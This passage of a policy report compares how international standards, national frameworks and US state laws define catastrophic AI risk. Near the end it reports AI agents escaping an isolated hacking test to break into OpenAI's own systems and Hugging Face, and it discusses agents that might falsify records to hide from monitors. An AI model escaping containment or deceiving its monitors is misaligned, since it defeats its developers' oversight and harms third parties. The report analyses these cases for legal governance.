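ANSI's announcement called for participants and did not mention a draft, thresholds or a completion date. No draft appears to be public, so it is not known whether the standard will define a dangerous capability. It could require each developer to set and justify its own thresholds, as the EU code does, or it could set common thresholds for all developers. The word "framework" in the title suggests the first approach, but the committee could still choose the second. A law passed now could not rely on the project for a definition of a dangerous capability.

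### Which standards developers say they follow

OpenAI describes its approach to frontier risks as "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It makes a stronger claim about information security, saying that its programme is "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards and listing ISO 27001 certification among its checks. An auditor can test the certification claim, but the claim to be "informed by" a standard is hard to disprove.

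Anthropic goes further on AI management. It says it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, an auditing firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic lists the certificate on its voluntary commitments page as independent validation of its "risk frameworks". But the certificate covers only the company's management, so it does not validate the thresholds.

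The companies borrow definitions of danger from the law or write their own. Much of the wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes from California's law and the EU code. Its CBRN entry, for example, repeats the code's phrase about lowering barriers to entry. But OpenAI's main internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, can use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI (2026) calls that policy "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the compliance document uses California's definition.

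Neither company cites a standard as the source of a capability threshold. If a legislature required them only to follow existing standards, they would have to change little about how they decide which models are too dangerous.

### Whether industry practice is ready to become a standard

Supporters of standardising company practice can point out that the leading developers' frameworks share a structure and a list of risks, and that some developers have used theirs for three years. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks contain concrete capability levels that ISO's documents lack, so a committee that ignored them would have to start from scratch. A shared standard would also stop a company from changing its thresholds on its own. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and changed its definition of automated AI research in three of them.

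Critics object that companies would in effect write their own limits into the standard, and Anthropic's record gives them some support. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin described in its policy. The policy's new version dropped the fixed margin because the science was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. Anthropic disclosed all this itself and judged the risk to be minimal, and its reasoning may well be right. But it needed no one else's permission to change a requirement it had not fully met. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google DeepMind's policy more broadly, describing it as improved but still reliant on internal judgement with limited external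 accountability.

The objection applies much more to the level of acceptable risk than to the rest of a framework. A committee could decide what training a "novice" has, which year's tools to use for comparison, and whether a model meets the threshold by helping to make a weapon or must also help to deploy it. Settling these points would remove several differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks without requiring anyone to decide how many expected deaths are tolerable. The companies' experience would be useful here, and other committee members could more easily spot their conflict of interest.

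The companies' documents support the critics on the level of acceptable risk. The Forum concluded that setting that level requires "inclusive public discourse" and appropriate governance as well as technical work. Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all relevant developers and determine whether their safety arguments are adequate. It warns that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

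Readiness for a standard also varies by risk. The biological thresholds are worded similarly enough for a committee to start drafting from them. For cyberattacks, a committee would first need to compare the companies' tiers, including those outside each company's best-known policy. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement. If INCITS adopted those exploratory tiers now, the standard would give them more authority than OpenAI's own policy does. OpenAI's public framework has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, which the company thinks monitoring after release may address better. The Forum is still working on common tests, and its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols as a goal.

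## National frameworks outside the US and EU, and codes agreed between governments

INCITS is drafting an American standard, but the large developers offer their models in dozens of countries, many of which have their own AI standards. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) compared 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. About two-thirds had what the report calls relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating AI standards.

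### What the 24-country comparison measured

The sample covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. For each country, Qiao and colleagues answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public information available by 31 August 2026, such as whether it had published a national AI standard. A "no" means only that they found no evidence. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest) on each of 22 indicators, but published no overall scores or rankings.

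To reach tier A on standards, a country needs a national AI standard, participating membership of SC 42, and at least one of three others: a certification or testing scheme, a standard it has issued or reviewed since 2024, or a public plan for standardisation. Tier S requires all five. An identical copy of an international standard counts as a national one, so India's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would meet the first condition. The two-thirds figure is therefore good evidence that countries take part in the ISO/IEC system, but not that they have set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

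Governments had made less progress on testing and control. Fewer than 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for red teaming and testing whole systems, about a quarter had them for incident reporting, and about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI. Testing needs specialist teams, tools and steady funding, as Qiao and colleagues point out, while a standards body can adopt an ISO text without any of these.

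### Five national approaches

The sample includes China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which have chosen quite different instruments.

| Country | Main documents | Do they bind developers? | Dangerous capabilities or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Names weapons knowledge and loss of control |
| China | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | Voluntary in form, but regulators rely on it | Mainly concerns unlawful and harmful content |
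| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | Names none; uses a computing threshold |
| Japan | AI promotion law and *AI Guidelines for Business* | The law has no penalties; the guidelines are voluntary | The guidelines draw on the G7's Hiroshima code |
| Singapore | Model governance frameworks and testing tools | No | Sets no capability threshold |
| United Kingdom | AISI's tests and a code on the cyber security of AI | No | AISI tests for several, but no law sets a limit |

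### China's frameworks and standards

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, guided the work. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to NIST's framework because both are guidance that may feed into later rules. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within another nine months.

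The framework covers nearly thirty risks. One is that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and the framework suggests keeping sensitive material of this kind out of the training data. For loss of control, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the scenario behind these measures, in which an AI's intelligence suddenly leaps and it then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power.

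Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risk, which has five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme, so a hospital regulator and an energy regulator could grade the same model differently. Grading by sector makes sense for ordinary uses but is awkward for a model that helps with weapons, because the danger doesn't depend on the sector in which a company sells the model.

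TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction escape their control. The framework includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

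China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, but companies must register many public services with the regulator, and their security assessments are expected to follow the standard. It grew out of a 2024 TC260 document that, unlike ISO's drafts on testing, sets pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

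A 95% refusal rate may be adequate for insults or false advertising, but it would be weak protection against someone designing a pathogen. If each new wording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, 20 attempts would give the user a

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

chance of at least one answer. In the 2024 document, TC260 also asked developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of them.

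China's next major standard will bind companies directly. In July 2026, the country's standards authority approved the drafting of a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Chinese law bars companies from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory standard. The usual contrast between voluntary standards and binding laws therefore does not always hold in China.

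Most of China's current standards work concerns everyday failures more than catastrophes. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report that proposed eight standards on agents and focused on problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. A state-led safety benchmark addresses data leaks and false statements (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The official count of nearly 200 key AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026) is therefore little evidence of how China would treat a model that could help build a weapon.

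This may change. TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. Zhou also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. The committee therefore has access to expertise on capability thresholds, though it does not appear to have published a standard that contains one.

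### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Developers of the systems trained with the most computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations used in training, ten times the EU's. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier EU example, which passed the EU threshold with 20 trillion tokens of training data, would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the Korean one.

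The Korean Act also regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy and hiring. Neither this category, which depends on where people use a system, nor the computing threshold defines a dangerous capability. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, the duty to report to a ministry probably matters more than the fine.

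Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but not fine them. The government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026, point developers of advanced systems to the Hiroshima code.

Singapore has published voluntary governance frameworks for generative AI and for agents, and in 2023 it opened a sandbox for evaluating generative AI. It has also worked with NIST on a crosswalk between its AI Verify testing framework and NIST's risk framework, but the crosswalk does not add thresholds that are missing from both documents.

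The United Kingdom has put more effort into testing than into rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, including tests of dangerous capabilities, but AISI has no legal power to stop a release. The government also issued a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on it within months. This is a useful precedent for turning a government's text into a standard, but the code covers protecting AI systems from attackers, which is easier to agree on than how much danger a model should be allowed to pose.

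### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It contains 11 voluntary actions, including testing before and after release, reporting on what models can and cannot do, and helping to develop international technical standards. The risks it lists for developers to consider include offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and ways AI could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons of mass destruction.

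The phrase about barriers reappears in the EU code and OpenAI's framework, and it has helped governments and companies talk about the same danger. But the Hiroshima code sets no numerical threshold either, so a developer could satisfy it by choosing its own.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the answers more easily than they can compare safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way. However, the OECD does not check whether companies do what they report.

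### The Seoul commitments and later proposals

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a set of commitments by AI companies. Twenty companies eventually signed, including American, European, Korean and Chinese firms. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

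The twelve published frameworks on METR's list are a considerable achievement for a voluntary pledge, but well short of 20. The promise to stop is harder to test. In February 2026, Anthropic made some of its commitments to delay conditional on competitors. Whether or not this was consistent with the Seoul text, no government could enforce it against Anthropic.

In a separate statement at the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closer to defining danger themselves by naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or self-replication. They intended to develop proposals on common thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced none. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the change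 in priorities through the summits' names, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

Diplomatic interest in safety has since grown again. A UN scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai that month to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Uuk, the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes the US midterm results will make one more likely.

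Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In a November letter, civil society groups asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators co-ordinate financial rules. Its recommendations are not binding, but members agree to implement them and to review one another's progress. An AI board that worked the same way could agree on capability thresholds without a treaty. Each government would still have to write them into its own law, and the board would have little influence over countries that did not join.

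### What developers and regulators would gain

If national rules aligned with the same standards, a developer could use one set of tests and documents in several markets. Suppose five governments each require an outside evaluation lasting 20 business days, the period suggested in the EU code. If only one evaluator is qualified, the developer would need 100 business days, or about five months, to complete the evaluations in turn, but only 20 if all five governments accepted the same report. Smaller developers would benefit most, because they have fewer staff to prepare five versions of the same evidence.

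A common method would also help regulators. Korean officials could use a British result without first working out what the British testers had counted as a success, and qualified evaluators could spend their time on new tests.

Even with a shared method, each government must trust the others' testers. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements on the indicator covering mutual recognition of certificates, cross-border disputes and enforcement, but that figure mostly reflects enforcement. A country can reach tier A without recognising any foreign certificate if it has conducted joint investigations, ruled on foreign AI providers, and set up a procedure for cross-border complaints or market access.

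### The duty to use international standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments a legal reason to align. Under Article 2.4, governments must base binding technical rules for products on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as national security or the protection of human health. A rule that follows the international standard and pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can try to rebut this.

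A dispute over sardines shows how the duty works. The European Community had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard allowed sellers to use it for others with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru challenged the European rule and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body held that Peru, as the complainant, had to prove that the standard was an effective and appropriate way to meet the European objectives, and had done so.

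A similar challenge to a law on frontier models would currently be difficult because the agreement covers goods, and most people use frontier models as an online service. The agreement could apply to a robot that contains a model, and lawyers could argue over whether it covers downloadable models. The WTO's separate agreement on services takes some account of international standards but contains no equivalent general duty to base rules on them.

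The complainant would also need a relevant standard. ISO/IEC 23894 might suit a rule on how companies manage risk. But a government that banned models above a certain level of biological capability could reply that no international standard sets such a level, and that a process standard would not achieve the ban's objective. The Hiroshima code would probably not count as an international standard, because the Appellate Body has required international standards bodies to be open to all WTO members. Enforcement is also weak, because the Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

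Trade law would matter more if ISO and the IEC agreed on a capability threshold for products. A country that wanted a stricter one would then have to be ready to explain why the international threshold was inadequate.

### The weakest shared requirement

Critics of regulatory alignment fear that a common text would contain only what the least demanding participant could accept. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish at least part of the framework. They do not all require outside evaluation, incident reports or protection for whistleblowers. A text limited to the shared duties would omit these three requirements and let each developer choose its own threshold.

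The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal were the lightest of the nine. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably reflects negotiation with the companies before the summit, but cautions that a preference for flexible rules does not prove that companies want less safety. Governments can face the same problem when they negotiate with one another. If the EU and South Korea adopted a common computing threshold of 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe. If they chose 10^25, South Korea would have to supervise many more models than it planned.

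Supporters of alignment can answer that a common standard only has to set a minimum. Even a modest standard would add duties in countries that have none, and the WTO agreement recognises each government's right to choose its own level of protection. But a minimum can become a maximum in practice, since companies can present any stricter national rule as a departure from international consensus.

Alignment may also work better for some dangers than for others. Chinese, European and American documents all mention help with weapons and loss of human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control political content. Few democracies would accept a standard that included such controls, but a committee could leave them out and still agree on how to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Governments would also have to share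 enough about their tests to trust one another's results, which is difficult when some of them see each other's models as a threat. In September 2026, China's state security minister described advanced American models as a serious risk to his country's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported.

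## Dangerous capabilities and behaviour defined in statute

Three US states have defined in law the danger they want frontier developers to manage, which all three call "catastrophic risk". Each definition combines a minimum amount of harm with a short list of things a model might do. California adopted its definition first, in SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly identical wording.

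### California's definition, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss.
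- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted text, a catastrophic risk must involve both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. *California’s SB 53*, a summary by the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, instead lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could injure only one person. Under the enacted text, the help counts only if it could contribute to harm above one of the two limits.

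SB 53 gives exact figures for the harm but none for its likelihood. In the earlier biological example, safeguards reduced the added risk of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people to one in 2,000 a year. That death toll is far above the law's threshold of 50, but the law does not settle whether a chance of one in 2,000 is "material", so North and South could reasonably reach different conclusions.

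The term "single incident" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model breaks into 500 companies over two months and costs each of them $3 million, or $1.5 billion in total. The damage is well over the limit if a court treats the campaign as one incident, but no break-in comes close if the court treats each one separately. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in share value does not. An attack that cost $200 million to repair and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would count as $200 million in damage.

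The weapons clause describes the quality of the help a model gives, whereas NIST's draft guidance and the EU code describe the effect of that help on the user. A model that corrected beginners' mistakes might triple a novice's chance of success without ever producing anything that would impress an expert. A developer could argue that such help was not "expert-level".

SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", and it covers one only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A criminal who directs a model through every stage of an attack on a power grid arguably provides all three. California's attorney general could argue that the clause means oversight by someone responsible, but the text does not specify whose oversight counts. On a plain reading, the law may not cover a human hacker who uses a model as a tool, a danger that the EU code does cover.

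The listed crimes include murder and theft, which depend partly on the offender's state of mind, so a court would have to imagine a person who did what the model did and decide what that person intended. Arson is not listed, so if a model burned down a warehouse by overriding the building's heating controls, a lawyer would probably have to call the act a cyberattack.

### What the definition excludes

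SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, provided the source is not a foundation model. This partly settles the dispute over baselines, because a developer cannot claim the exclusion by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same dangerous instructions. But if someone copied those instructions onto a public website, a later developer could argue that the exclusion now applied.

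Much depends on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from September, explains the definition on the grounds that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making one. A working laboratory protocol based on ten scientific papers contains much the same facts as the papers, but in a different form.

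The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a model would not count. The last exclusion covers harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

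SB 53 uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that have already happened. A developer must report one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
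- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

These rules can produce odd results. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person breaks a wrist as a result, but not if the model causes $900 million of damage and nobody is hurt, unless the clause on deception applies. That clause is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm.

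SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider version of the list, in which the theft of weights counts even if it damages only property. This version helps determine which employees the law protects but does not extend the duty to report.

### Thresholds left to the developer

SB 53 defines harms and conduct, but it does not specify how capable a model must be before a developer has to act. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a frontier safety framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates standards and how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company therefore decides which test results show that a model could cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

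The law gives companies a reason to write vague thresholds, because a company must comply with the framework it publishes and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply certain safeguards to any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon. If it releases such a model without them, the attorney general has a strong case. A violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to take "appropriate measures" when risks become "significant".

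Publication creates some pressure in the other direction, since journalists and researchers can compare the two frameworks and criticise South's. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But no state office is responsible for deciding whether a threshold is adequate, whereas the AI Office can do so under the EU code.

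### The vetoed bill and the July 2025 draft

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have regulated developers much more directly. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other grave harms of comparable severity. A court could therefore have applied the definition to dangers the bill didn't list.

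SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent danger would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum for a first offence would have been $50 million, which is 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

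Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large model. A working group of academics he appointed then recommended transparency and a focus on marginal risk.

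Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped liability for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) quotes his summary of the change, "No liability." *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the bill does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

The draft of July 2025 contained the term "dangerous capability", which the same Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), sets out. It meant a model's capacity to do any of four things. Two of them, expert-level help with CBRN weapons and evading control, survive in the enacted law as conduct. The other two changed considerably:

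| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct or assist in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
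| Theft of model weights | An incident in itself | An incident only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death, injury or financial damage | An incident only if it causes death or injury |

The draft would have covered the criminal who used a model to attack a power grid, if the harm was large enough, and it would have treated the 500 break-ins as one scheme. It was narrower than the final law only in the number of casualties. But the draft didn't specify how much help with a cyberattack counted as assistance, or how reliably a model had to be able to give it, so "dangerous capability" was not a capability threshold as companies use the term.

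According to the September analysis, the bill's authors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They folded "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk, limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm, and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### New York and Illinois

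New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it also had a tighter test of causation than SB 53. The harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct, that conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the developer must have been able to prevent the harm by reasonable means.

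Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its entire text with that of California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The compromise used California's wording for much of the law but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

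Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls it the first US state AI law to require independent audits of compliance. The table compares California's law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
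|---|---|---|---|
| Harm level | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same |
| Listed conduct | Expert-level CBRN help; an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Same | Same |
| Covered developers | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Same as California |
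| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027, "in detail" | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

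The first two rows matter most to a developer that operates nationwide, because it can assess its models once against a single definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. No standards body approved it, but it provides the consistency that standards bodies usually aim for. The other two states have also copied any mistakes in California's definition.

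The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. A company that sets a loose threshold in its framework and respects it can therefore get a good report. The audit will still make it harder for a company to publish a careful procedure and ignore it.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so the test would show the models' true capabilities, and had isolated the models from the internet. The models got past the isolation and attacked both OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's.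 OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

SB 53 requires a report only if at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is assumed here. The model responsible for much of the activity was for internal use only, but this makes no difference under the California law, which covers a model's development and use as well as its release.

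The models' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well. Breaking into another company's systems is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could argue that its staff were supervising the test, but a model that escapes from an isolated environment is also evading its developer's control, and the clause on evading control applies whether or not anyone is supervising.

Most of the incident rules do not apply because the harm was too small. No reports suggest that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion, so the break-in does not qualify as a catastrophic risk that materialised or as a loss of control that caused injury. Even if the agents had obtained a frontier model's weights, SB 53's clause on weights would require a report only if someone had died or been injured as a result.

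Only the clause on deception remains, and three phrases in it decide the result.

1. **"Deceptive techniques."** Exploiting a software flaw to get out of a closed environment is not obviously deceptive. A burglar who finds an unlocked window has not deceived the owner. Disguising the activity from OpenAI's monitors would be deceptive.
2. **An evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior."** OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but not to see whether the models would subvert OpenAI's own controls. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI would have a better defence if a court read the phrase to mean hacking in general.
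3. **"Materially increased catastrophic risk."** Agents that can break out of a test and into another company without help could plausibly cause a much larger attack. But OpenAI could reply that the incident revealed a risk that already existed and did not increase it.

The state would have to win on all three points, and the first looks like the hardest. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

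| Change to the facts | Would OpenAI have to report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The agents also disrupt a hospital, and one patient is injured | Yes, as a loss of control that caused bodily injury |
| Nobody is hurt, but the damage reaches $900 million | Only if the clause on deception applies |
| The damage reaches $1.1 billion | Probably, if the risk was foreseeable and a court treats the attack as a single incident |
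| The agents send false records to OpenAI's monitors to hide the attack | Possibly, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased |
| They do the same in a test of whether they would deceive the monitors | No, unless the attack also causes injury or more than $1 billion of damage |

The July 2025 draft would probably have led to a different result. Under that draft, loss of control counted as an incident if it caused any financial damage, and Hugging Face presumably had to pay for investigation and repairs. SB 1047 might also have applied, since its penalties covered violations that damaged or misappropriated property, but the state would first have had to show that OpenAI broke one of the bill's rules, for example by failing to take reasonable safety measures. The New York and Illinois laws will not help with a similar incident in 2027, because their 72-hour deadline, though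 much shorter than California's, applies to the same four kinds of incident.

SB 53 could still apply to the break-in through OpenAI's published framework, which has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI broke one of the commitments it wrote for itself in that framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt.

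### Precision against coverage

Courts can easily apply the parts of these laws that depend on the number of casualties, a company's revenue or whether a report arrived on time. Terms such as "expert-level", "meaningful" and "materially contribute" need judgement, but courts often rule on similar terms, and expert witnesses can help them. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a model had distorted the beliefs of a large population, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess. All three state laws avoid this problem because they do not cover manipulation unless it leads to one of the listed disasters.

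The drawback is narrower coverage. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm, including disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to the environment, than any of the state laws. If a model shut down a city's water supply for a week and nobody was seriously hurt, the incident could fall below both of California's harm thresholds, but the EU code would require a report within two days.

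An open-ended test, such as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", can cover dangers that the legislature did not foresee. Courts have long experience of deciding what is reasonable in negligence cases. But a developer may learn what the test requires only after losing a lawsuit, and judges in different cases may disagree. A list of specific conduct gives companies better notice of what the law covers and what it does not.

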